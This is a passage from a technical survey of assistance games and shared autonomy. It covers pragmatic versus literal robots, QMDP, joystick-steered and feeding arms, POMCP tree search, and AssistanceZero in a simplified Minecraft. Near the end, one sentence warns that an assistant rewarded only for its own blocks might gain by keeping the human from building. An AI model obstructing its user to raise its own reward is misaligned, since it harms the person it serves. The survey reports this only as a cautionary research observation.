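The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, $\phi(\tau)$ lists the path's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ lists the average totals the robot would expect from a person with the true $\theta$. A larger $\eta$ makes the human give up more reward to produce a path from which the robot will infer the right weights.

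On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there. The robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The teacher visited both areas, and the robot's estimate came much closer to the truth. Over 500 random sets of weights, robots that learned from the teacher had significantly lower regret, meaning that they lost less reward compared with a robot that knew the true weights. Their estimates of the weights were also more accurate. (How much the teaching helps depends on how reliable the robot expects the human to be.)

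Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to stop behaving like experts. A robot that assumes a teacher takes a detour because they enjoy it would then infer the wrong preferences.

### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

Not teaching the robot can be inefficient, and in the block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac it can even leave the human with no way to get what they want. The task starts with a stack of two blocks. The human adds one block, and then the robot adds one. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side of the stack, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1, and each wrong one earns −1.

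A block at the side suits both shapes, so even a perfectly reliable human can raise a literal robot's belief in the low shape only so far. If the prior probability of the low shape is $b$, the formula given earlier puts the ceiling at

$$\frac{2b}{1+b} .$$

The robot will add its own block at the side only if this belief is at least 1/2. Setting $2b/(1+b) = 1/2$ gives $b = 1/3$. When $b$ is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't get it, because the robot completes the tall shape whichever move they make. If they put their block at the side, the robot still favours the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If they put theirs on top, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and puts the last block at the side.

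A pragmatic robot can escape the ceiling after one round of reasoning about a human who reasons about a literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in four stages:

1. A human works alone and chooses the best actions for the task.
2. A literal robot assumes that human, updates its belief, and chooses its response with some noise, according to a Boltzmann model with its own reliability parameter $\beta_R$.
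3. A teaching human predicts the literal robot's response to each action and chooses the action with the best overall result.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes the teaching human, updates its belief again, and takes the best action.

Take a prior of 0.3 for the low shape and $\beta_R = 1$. If the human's block goes at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape is 0.46, and it adds its own at the side with probability 0.46. If the human's block goes on top, the literal robot is certain of the tall shape, but because of the noise it still puts its own block on top with probability 0.12. The teaching human therefore expects these rewards:

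| Human's block | If the human wants the low shape | If the human wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape should put the block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should put it on top. The two moves were equally good for the tall shape when the human worked alone, but now putting the block on top is better. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can be certain that the human wants the low shape, as long as its prior gave that shape some probability.

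The noise in the second stage is essential because it gives a person who wants the tall shape a reason to choose the informative place for their block. Without noise, a literal robot at this prior would always end up building the tall shape, so either place would do equally well. With noise, the robot might slip, and the two places are no longer equally good.

When the robot's prior is very lopsided, the tie breaks by only a small margin. At a prior of 0.01, the same formulas give a person who wants the tall shape an advantage of 0.017 for putting the block on top. For a block at the side to change which shape the pragmatic robot considers more likely, the human's $\beta$ would have to be about 270, compared with just over 1 at a prior of 0.3. No real person chooses that precisely. The result that the robot becomes certain from any prior holds only in the limit of a perfectly rational human.

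Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the optimal pair of policies for the whole game under two conditions. First, the teaching human's best actions under one hypothesis must not overlap with those under any other. Second, each of those actions, followed by the right robot response, must yield as much reward as if the robot had known $\theta$ from the start. No pair of policies can outperform a team whose robot knows $\theta$ from the start, so a pair that matches that team must be optimal.

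A short algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A_H| \times |A_R|$. If they hold, the algorithm returns the meaning of each action, and the robot doesn't need to plan over beliefs. Like the approximation in the next section, the method assumes that the robot will know the goal after one step, but under these conditions the assumption is true.

The conditions are strict. Each hypothesis needs at least one human action of its own, so there must be at least as many actions as hypotheses. A person can't show which of millions of house plans they want by placing one block. The paperclip task fails the second condition, because a person with $\theta = 0.49$ gives up a little reward to send the message. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave two cases to future work: partial signals and messages spread over several steps.

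The only tests are calculations of the robot's belief in the two-shape task, with no human participants. As the assumed human becomes more reliable, the literal robot's belief levels off at $2b/(1+b)$ and the pragmatic robot's belief approaches 1, as the proofs predict.

### When people do not teach

A pragmatic robot relies on people to send signals, but some may not. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone working alone or to make the opposite mistake.

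The workbench gives the four cases, counting only the reward for the delivery:

| | Person who teaches | Person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 10 | 2 |
| Literal robot | 6 | 6 |

The literal robot always brings the tray. The pragmatic robot brings part A after every step to the left and part B after every step to the right. If the person doesn't teach, the pragmatic robot brings the right part only 60% of the time and gets an average reward of 2.

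Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings of robot and human rank in the same order in every game with a shared reward. A pragmatic robot with a teacher does at least as well as a literal robot with a teacher, because the pragmatic robot is a best response to teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who doesn't teach, because teachers choose their actions to improve on the result without teaching. With someone who doesn't teach, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to that person. So a literal robot that wrongly assumes no teaching never does worse than a pragmatic robot that wrongly assumes teaching.

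The robots were tested on data from real people, which Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would also be paid for that person's points. The robots then had to guess the reward function from the path.

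As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

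One partial explanation is that many of the supposed teachers weren't teaching in the way the model assumed. The teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. The participants must also have differed from the model in other ways, because when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which was still better than the literal robot's.

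The pragmatic robot didn't do better with a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour either, even though that model predicted people's actions far better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example why this can happen. Two models are each given nine observations, and the first assigns a higher probability to the people's actions. But it gives the ambiguous action the same probability under both hypotheses, so seeing that action provides no evidence for either one. The second model predicts actions less well but gives the correct hypotheses a higher joint probability across all nine observations, 0.148 against 0.125. A robot needs a model that separates the hypotheses well, and predicting behaviour better doesn't guarantee that.

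Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot has an advantage even when its model of the human is wrong: it responds more to what people do, so people have more control over the outcome. Their block task makes it possible to compare the two positions. Suppose the people who don't teach are otherwise perfectly reliable. A literal robot with a prior below 1/3 for the low shape always builds the tall one. A pragmatic robot always succeeds with teachers, but it fails whenever someone who wants the tall shape happens to put their block at the side. The rates of building the right shape are:

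| Prior for the low shape | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot, person teaches | Pragmatic robot, person doesn't | Share of teachers at which the robots tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 65% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% | 50.5% | 98% |

Milli and Dragan's ordering holds in every row, but it doesn't determine which robot to build. At a prior of 0.3, the pragmatic robot is better on average if at least one person in seven teaches. At 0.01, it is better only if almost everyone teaches, because it keeps mistaking ordinary moves for rare requests.

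The 1% of people who want the low shape never get it from the literal robot, whatever they do, but anyone who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either shape. The averages leave out this difference, which is what matters most to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. The argument for the pragmatic robot is strongest when someone uses the robot every day and can learn to direct it. It is weaker when the robot infers a reward from one recorded path, as in Milli and Dragan's test, where the participants never saw what the robot had inferred.

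Other evidence for pragmatic learners comes mostly from simulations. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) pairs artificial teachers with artificial learners. Its pragmatic learner also practises inferring its own goals from its own behaviour. This reduced ambiguity, which helped most when the teacher gave few demonstrations. But those teachers had been trained to make their goals easy to tell apart, and human teachers may not do this.

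Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human's part instead, by building robots that are easy to teach. Simulations by Malik and colleagues give this some support, since success depended heavily on whether the human taught, even when the robot had been trained with a wrong assumption about the human's reliability.

### Learning a convention over many rounds

The optimal pair requires the human and robot to have agreed on a convention beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies whether they can develop one through repeated play. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a new $\theta$ and acts, the robot sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robots described so far, this one sees its reward after each round. The sequence of preferences can be anything, as long as it is fixed before play starts.

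The measure of success compares the total reward with that of the best fixed convention, which someone could choose only after seeing all the preferences. If $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$, the *assistance regret* is

$$c \max_{\pi_H,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t ,$$

with $c = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players under which this regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the team earns at least 63% of what the best convention would have earned.

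With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion conventions, yet an efficient method can still find a good one. The robot's half of a convention works like a menu from which each human action selects one response. A human who knows the menu and $\theta$ picks the best item, so the players only need to find a good menu. Menus also have diminishing returns. For a person who wants part A, adding the tray to an empty menu is worth 6, but adding it to a menu that already offers part A is worth nothing. Known efficient algorithms for problems with diminishing returns get within a factor of $1 - 1/e$ of the best choice. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor here unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

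The human computes a good convention from past preferences, follows the human's half of it, and changes it as rarely as possible. The robot treats each human action as a separate learning problem, tries out responses, and adapts quickly when one stops working. The team's regret is at most the regret of the human's choice of conventions, plus what the robot loses while catching up after each change, plus a small term for the chance of more changes than expected. A team can therefore do worse when the human keeps switching to better signals than when the human keeps using a mediocre set.

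If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human spell out a whole new menu through a string of actions, the robot doesn't have to discover the menu by trial and error. The regret then grows only as $T^{1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. Under these bounds, cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with the code and 10,000 times as many without it. Whether players can reach the $T^{1/2}$ rate without a code is an open question.

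The human's algorithm would be hard for a person to carry out, because they would have to optimize over menus and then follow the result consistently. The guarantee also covers only rounds in which each player acts once. Nobody has yet proved a comparable result for long tasks with a single fixed preference, such as cooking one meal or building one house.

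## Acting as if the goal will be known at the next step

A robot arm that has to respond to a joystick fifty times a second can't plan over every belief it might come to hold. The *QMDP approximation* is a cheap substitute. The robot scores each possible action as if it would learn the person's goal immediately afterwards:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s,b,a_R) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q^*(s,a_R;\theta).$$

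Here $Q^*(s,a_R;\theta)$ is the value of taking $a_R$ now and then acting optimally for a known goal $\theta$. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each $\theta$, solve the ordinary MDP in which the robot knows that $\theta$ is true and the human follows $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$. The robot can often do this before the task starts.
2. During the task, update the belief after every human action.
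3. Weight each action's Q-values by the belief, add them up, and take the action with the highest total. Then return to step 2.

The rule goes back to a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling. Another name for it is *hindsight optimization*.

This method takes little computation because the robot never plans for how its belief might change. It solves one MDP per goal, however long the task is. Once the robot has the Q-values, scoring an action takes one multiplication per goal.

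The robot still hedges, because it must choose one next action for all the goals. If the three deliveries are the only options at the workbench, each delivery's score is its expected reward, and the robot brings the tray.

Planning with the average reward function also leads to the tray, but it rests on the opposite assumption. That robot plans as if it will never learn anything more, so it needs a whole plan that suits every goal reasonably well. A QMDP robot needs only a shared next action. The true value of the best plan lies between the two estimates, since a robot that knew the goal could always copy one that didn't. With one question allowed and answers that are right 90% of the time, the estimates at the workbench are 6 and 9, and the true value is 7. (QMDP is exact if the person's next action really does reveal the goal, as in the one-round block-building game.)

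### Steering towards two objects at once

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a robot control the same machine together. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied QMDP to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks towards one of several objects. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants.

The system infers the goal from the user's joystick input, using the Boltzmann model with costs in place of rewards. Pushing forward raises the probability of the objects ahead, and then pushing left raises the probability of those on the left. An object may have many acceptable grasps (a ball has 16), so the planner defines the cost of reaching an object as the cost of reaching its lowest-cost grasp.

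To get the Q-values, the robot also needs an assumption about what the person will do for the rest of the task. Javdani and colleagues describe two:

- **Both act.** The robot predicts the person's inputs at every future step with its human model. This is the standard QMDP calculation.
- **The robot takes over.** The robot assumes that the person lets go of the joystick and it finishes alone. For simple cost functions, a formula then gives the Q-values directly. They also no longer depend on the human model, so errors in that model can affect only the belief.

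The experiments used the second method. Its assumption is implausible for someone holding a joystick, but the robot recalculates so often that the assumption only has to hold briefly.

Suppose that the remaining cost is proportional to the distance to the object. Moving in a direction then helps with each object to the extent that it points at that object, and the best small movement is along

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, n_\theta ,$$

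where $n_\theta$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand to object $\theta$. If one object is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the other is 30 degrees to the right, and both are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel and the forward parts add up to 0.87. The robot moves forward at nearly full strength although it has no idea which object the person wants. At a belief of 0.6 in the left object, it still moves forward at 0.87, with a sideways pull of only 0.1.

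If the hand is directly between the objects, the two arrows point in opposite directions. At even odds they cancel, and the robot adds nothing to the person's command. The robot's pull grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, so at 0.6 to 0.4 it has a strength of 0.2. The amount of help follows from the expected cost, so a designer doesn't have to write a rule for when to help.

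The robot should infer the goal from the person's inputs, not from its own movements. Many goal predictors use only the hand's starting and current positions, which works if the person made the whole movement. In shared autonomy, the robot made some of it. If the robot thinks the goal is probably A and moves towards A, the new position counts as further evidence for A. Suppose the belief in A is 0.6 and each of the robot's movements multiplies the odds by 1.5, as each of the person's steps did at the workbench. After five movements the belief is 0.92, although the person hasn't touched the joystick. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying together only the probabilities of the person's inputs, each calculated from the position in which the person made it.

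### Faster, but with a mind of its own

The usual alternative at the time was *predict-then-blend*. The robot predicts the single most likely goal, works out its own movement towards it, and mixes that movement with the person's command. The more confident the robot is, the more weight it gives its own movement. Blending can go wrong even when both commands are sensible, because nothing checks the combined command. If the person steers to the left of a post and the robot to the right, the average may hit the post.

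Javdani and colleagues compared their belief method with a blending method by Dragan and Srinivasa, using the same goal predictor for both. Ten people with experience in robotics, none of whom had used the system before, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. With the belief method, they were significantly faster ($p = 0.006$) and used the joysticks significantly less ($p = 0.021$). The difference was greatest in the trials that took longest with blending.

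Participants leaned towards blending even though it was slower. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 on average and the belief method 4.1. On a second scale, where 1 meant a preference for blending and 7 a preference for the belief method, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, but participants did feel significantly more in control with blending. One who had noticed that the belief method was faster still disliked the feeling that the robot "has a mind of its own".

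The recordings show two ways of using the belief method. Some people who preferred it let the robot do most of the task and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending still finished sooner with the belief method, but they often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was approaching the object in a way they wouldn't have chosen.

The study doesn't cleanly separate planning for a belief from planning for a best guess. The blending method calculated confidence from the distance to the nearest grasp and gave no help beyond a certain distance. Part of the difference in speed may come from one method helping from the start and the other helping only at the end.

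### Eating and wrapping presents

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports both the first study and a second, in which the timing of the help mattered a great deal. In the second study, 23 participants used a fork on an assistive arm to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time, so participants had to keep switching between three modes. The hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning.

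With the blending method, the goal remained uncertain 69% of the time. Blending first helped after 29.4 seconds on average, whereas people using the belief method finished in 18.5 seconds on average. The belief method could turn the fork straight away because every bite required it. It was significantly faster than blending and succeeded more often, and 8 of 22 participants never had to switch modes with it. This time, participants ranked it significantly above blending. One said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

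A fully autonomous arm that chose the bite itself was faster still, but several people complained that it didn't get them the bite they wanted. On average, participants ranked steering without help above both full autonomy and blending, though the differences weren't significant. With the belief method, when the camera had misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

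The 2017 paper also tests the rule on a team where the human and robot have separate jobs. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped them, and they couldn't both work on the same box at once. The robot had to guess which box the person would go to next and choose a different one. With QMDP, it moved towards boxes the person was unlikely to want, and changed course as its belief changed. A second version waited until it gave one box a 50% probability of being the person's next, then committed to stamping another. A third stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

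The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two from all the analyses, and five more from the collision measurements.

| | Belief method | Predict, then commit | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Average time the robot needed | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Trials in which a collision occurred | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. The committed robot spent 0.44% of the time that close, significantly more than the 0% with the belief method. People stood idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with the belief method, compared with 1.62 seconds when the order was fixed.

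The belief method was the safest of the three versions and the slowest. It was slower partly because the other two used a better motion planner, which a robot can use once it has settled on a destination. Participants rated the three versions about equally, but they rated any version lower after a collision.

### Waiting for an answer nobody gives

A QMDP robot never acts in order to learn, because it expects to know the goal at the next step anyway. At the workbench, this can stop it from doing anything at all. Suppose the robot can ask a question, which subtracts 1 and always gets a correct answer, or stand idle, which subtracts 0.5 and reveals nothing. If it knew the goal after either action, it would bring the right part and earn 10. With a belief of 0.6 in part A, the scores are:

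| Action | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Bring part A | 2 | 2 |
| Bring part B | −2 | −2 |
| Bring the tray | 6 | 6 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 |
| Stand idle | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The true value of idling is $10 - 1 - 0.5 = 8.5$, because the best the robot can do afterwards is to ask. But QMDP gives idling 9.5, so the robot idles. At the next step its belief is still 0.6 and the scores are the same, so it idles again. With no deadline, it idles forever, losing half a point each time. If it has to deliver at the tenth step, it idles nine times and then brings the tray, for a total of 1.5.

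QMDP can also make a robot ask too readily. The score doesn't depend on the accuracy of the answer, so a question scores 9 even if the answer is right only 80% of the time. If the robot can't idle, it asks this question, although the question's true value is 5.64 and the tray would have earned 6.

Javdani and colleagues think these failures matter little in shared autonomy because the person constantly supplies information without being asked. They add that a robot that deliberately gathered information would move the arm to places where the person's inputs for different goals differ most, and that users would probably find this frustrating.

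QMDP can still do badly when the robot gets information without asking for it. Suppose the robot can't ask its question, but the person keeps stepping left or right while it idles, and each step is as informative as the first. A QMDP robot delivers a part only when that scores more than the 9.5 it assigns to idling, which requires a belief above 0.975. Starting from 0.6, reaching that belief takes about 47 steps on average. The robot loses nearly 24 points waiting to make a delivery worth less than 10, when it could have scored 6 by bringing the tray immediately. The arm in the grasping study had an easier problem because evidence arrived quickly and moving forward was useful in the meantime.

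A robot that needs to ask questions can plan them exactly if the problem is small. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that does this for questions about obstacles, with a penalty for each question.

### Assistants that open doors and fetch ingredients

Fern and colleagues prove that exact planning remains PSPACE-complete even for a much simpler assistant that can only make offers. For each action the user might take, this assistant has a matching *helper action*, such as opening the door the user is about to go through. The user always accepts an offer that suits their goal, which earns a reward of 1, and can ignore any other offer at no loss.

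Finding the best policy is hard, but a greedy helper comes close to it. The helper keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done. At each step, it offers the action that suits the largest share of these goals, weighted by their prior probabilities.

Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals holding at least half of that probability, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, the action the user took instead must also suit less than half, because otherwise the helper would have offered it, and only the goals that this action suits remain possible. With 64 equally likely goals, the helper can therefore make at most six wrong offers, however long the task is.

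In general, the expected regret compared with a helper that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the prior,

$$-\sum_\theta b_0(\theta) \log_2 b_0(\theta),$$

where $b_0$ is the belief at the start. If one goal has probability 1/2 and 32 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 3.5, so the helper makes at most 3.5 wrong offers on average. There isn't much room for improvement in the worst case. Fern and colleagues construct a task with the shape of a branching tree in which any assistant facing 64 goals makes at least three wrong offers on average.

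The guarantee depends on wrong offers being harmless. It says nothing about the workbench, where the wrong part loses 10 points.

For assistants in general, Fern and colleagues use the QMDP score with two simplifications. The first keeps a default model of the user instead of solving every MDP again each time the model changes. The second, called a *rollout*, assumes that the assistant will help once and the user will then finish alone. The program simulates this many times for each goal and averages the results. The grasping study used the reverse assumption for its robot arm, that the person would stop and the robot would finish.

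Twelve graduate students tested the assistants in two games. In the doorman game, they crossed a grid of 49 rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the assistant could open one door after each of their actions. In the kitchen game, they cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could do everything except pour ingredients or put them back on the shelf. The table compares the number of actions users took with the number an efficient user would have needed alone.

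| Game | How the assistant scored actions | Needed alone | Taken with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | QMDP, default user model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doorman | Rollouts, updated user model | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | QMDP, default user model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | Rollouts, default user model | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

Opening doors at random would have saved 25% in the doorman game, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. (It couldn't save everything because the user always had to open the first door.)

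In the kitchen, the QMDP assistant tended to do nothing until it was nearly sure of the recipe, while the one with rollouts stepped in earlier. The QMDP assistant's waiting is probably a milder form of the idling problem, since it plans as if it will know the recipe by its next turn, which makes a delay look nearly harmless. The assistant with rollouts plans as if it will help only once, so it has a reason to fetch something useful now.

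Fern and colleagues also tried looking several steps ahead before applying the rollout score, this time with simulated users. In the doorman game, the saving rose from 54% to 62%, but the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, looking ahead made almost no difference. The simulated users followed exactly the model that the search used, which should have favoured searching. Using the scores without the search therefore seems to have sacrificed little in these games.

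Their last test used 810 real requests to open or save a file among 226 folders, with a simulated user responding to the suggestions. With an existing tool that suggested three folders only once per request, the user needed an average of 1.37 clicks. The new assistant considered every folder and revised its suggestions after each click, which reduced the average to 1.23.

### Recent robots that use the whole belief

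Newer systems often let the belief determine how much the robot helps as well as where it goes. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, describe an arm that picks items out of a box while the operator watches on a screen. The robot infers the item from the operator's gaze and joystick movements, then plans ten steps ahead to minimize a cost whose main part is

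$$\hat H\, \lVert p - p_h \rVert^2 + (1-\hat H) \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \lVert p - g_\theta \rVert^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the position of the robot's hand, $p_h$ is the position the operator has asked for, and $g_\theta$ is the position of item $\theta$. The weight $\hat H$ is the entropy of the belief, scaled to be 1 when all items are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. The robot therefore follows the operator when it is unsure and moves toward the item when it is confident.

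The belief stays fixed within each plan, so this method is closer to planning with an average reward function than to QMDP. The squared distances can also draw the robot toward a point between two possible goals, which is where the earlier robot stopped. If the belief is split evenly between two of the six items, $\hat H$ is 0.39. Without speed limits or obstacles, the lowest-cost position is then 61% of the way from the operator's chosen position to the midpoint between the items, where there may be nothing to pick up. The operator's next movement or glance will usually make one item more likely than the other.

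Twenty participants needed 4.4 seconds per item with this system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two alternatives. They felt about equally in control with this system and the faster alternative, which was given the right item in advance and helped only near it. The slower alternative weighted all the items by distance. Neither alternative used gaze to decide when to help, and neither planned for a goal predicted from the same evidence. The result is therefore good evidence for helping early, but weak evidence for using a whole belief instead of a best guess.

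The comparison with a best guess is central to *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026). Their system learns to adjust how strongly it helps based on the full belief and nearby obstacles. In a study with 12 people moving a cursor, it reached the target in 98.3% of trials, compared with 92.5% for the best of the other automatic methods, and took 3.3 seconds instead of 5.1. However, the other methods were learned controllers of quite different designs. To isolate the effect of the belief, Farhadi and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all goals, and the average time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. This shows that information about the goal is useful, but a robot with a single best guess also has such information.

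Their theorem doesn't settle the question either. Its formula measures how much a robot with a belief loses compared with one that knows the goal. They present the theorem as showing the advantage of using the whole belief over using the most probable goal, but the most probable goal doesn't appear in the formula.

A fair test would use the same predictor and the same rule for when to help, and vary only whether the robot plans for the whole belief or just the most probable goal. The feeding study comes closer to this than the 2026 studies do, but its two methods began helping at different times.

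A robot can't solve a separate problem in advance for every goal when the set of goals is open-ended. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter, which represents a belief with a limited set of sampled candidates. In a study with 12 people, its method inferred their goals more accurately and spent more of its time helping than CASPER, another system that uses a large pretrained model to anticipate goals.

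Hedging also hides the robot's belief from the person, a drawback that expected cost doesn't capture. An arm that moves forward because both objects are ahead looks the same as one that has picked the wrong object. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, found a similar problem in robots that take the shortest path to their best guess. When objects lie in similar directions, people keep steering because they can't tell that the robot has understood them, or they notice a mistake too late.

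Their robot also plans for the most probable goal, $\theta^*$, but it gives extra credit to movements that set this goal apart from the others:

$$\log \pi_H(a_R \mid s,\theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \ne \theta^*} \pi_H(a_R \mid s,\theta).$$

The robot now applies the human model to its own movement, as if a person had made it. A movement scores well if someone who wanted $\theta^*$ would be likely to make it and someone who wanted anything else would be unlikely to. The robot therefore swings wide of the cup to show that it is going for the tissue, and the person can stop steering or correct the robot. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, participants understood the robot's guess significantly better than with standard shared autonomy and had to steer less.

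## Tree search over a very large set of goals

The QMDP approximation needs Q-values for every goal, but a Minecraft player might want to build so many different houses that no computer could solve a separate problem for each. Tree search avoids this by simulating possible futures one at a time, each with a goal sampled from the belief. Most of the simulations try the actions that have turned out best so far.

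Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced the standard method, POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning). For a robot with a fixed human model, one simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis $\theta$ from the current belief.
2. Choose a robot action, draw the human's action from $\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)$, and move to the next state. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
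3. Add that history to the tree and play on with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
4. Add up the discounted rewards under the sampled $\theta$, and use the total to update the average return of every history along the way.

Each node of the tree stands for a history $h$ of actions and observations. For each robot action $a$, the program stores the average return $V(ha)$ and the number of tries $N(ha)$. In step 2 it takes the action with the highest

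$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}} ,$$

where $N(h)$ counts all visits to the node. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how much this matters. When time runs out, the robot takes the action with the highest average return.

None of these steps applies Bayes' rule, but the belief still changes correctly along each branch. At the workbench, the robot has a belief of 0.6 that the person wants part A, and its question gets the right answer 90% of the time. Of 1,000 simulations that start with the question, the person wants A in about 600 and answers "A" in 540 of those. In another 40, the person wants B but answers "A" by mistake. So the person wants A in 540 of the 580 simulations in the branch for the answer "A", which is the 0.931 that Bayes' rule gave. Bringing part A in this branch earns 8.62 on average, as before.

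Each simulation uses a sampled $\theta$, but the program must not use that value to choose the robot's actions. It may use only the averages stored at the node, which mix all the hypotheses that could have led there. If the simulated robot brought the right part for each sampled $\theta$, the program would overvalue the question, as QMDP does.

Silver and Veness prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the task has a finite length and the starting belief is correct. The error comes from simulations that tried bad actions, and it shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. They also tested POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, in which the player senses only what is nearby. It scored 260 on average without expert hints, compared with 130 for a planner that sampled from the belief in the same way but built no tree. In Battleship, the tree helped only a little,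 because the available shots differed little in value and the returns varied a lot.

POMCP also uses simulation to update the belief after a real action. It stores the belief as a set of sampled states, picks one at random, simulates the action the robot has just taken, and keeps the result if the simulated observation matches the real one. In assistance, $\theta$ never changes, so the update can only copy candidates from the original sample, and even a million sampled houses would almost certainly not include the one the player wants. Silver and Veness add altered copies of the surviving candidates, for example by swapping two ships in Battleship. For a house with hundreds of blocks, someone would have to invent alterations that produce plausible houses.

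A large set of robot actions is also a problem, because each one adds a branch at every node. (Malik and colleagues used their modified Bellman update to keep the human's decision rules out of the tree, which raised the average value on a four-recipe cooking task from 0.43 to 0.63.)

### A house that only one player can see

AssistanceZero, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, replaces the sampled candidates with a neural network that predicts the goal. They tested it in a simplified Minecraft with a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment.

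The goals are houses that people built for an earlier research project, with separate sets for training and testing. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The reward is the reduction in the number of place and break actions still needed to finish the house, so it is 1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one. Some work, like digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, but the final decorations require a lot.

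Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly according to the rewards it earns. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. The shared reward is noisy because it depends heavily on what the human does, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noise is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points. The best of the 21 configurations they tried rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

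### One network with four outputs

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search and plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. An assistant can't compute the next state without knowing what the human will do, or the reward without knowing $\theta$. The network therefore reads the history $h$ and has four outputs, called heads:

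- a policy $\pi(a_R \mid h)$, which suggests robot actions worth trying;
- a value $V(h)$, which estimates the return from here on;
- a belief $p(\theta \mid h)$, which gives a probability for each block type at each location;
- a prediction $p(a_H \mid h)$ of the human's next action.

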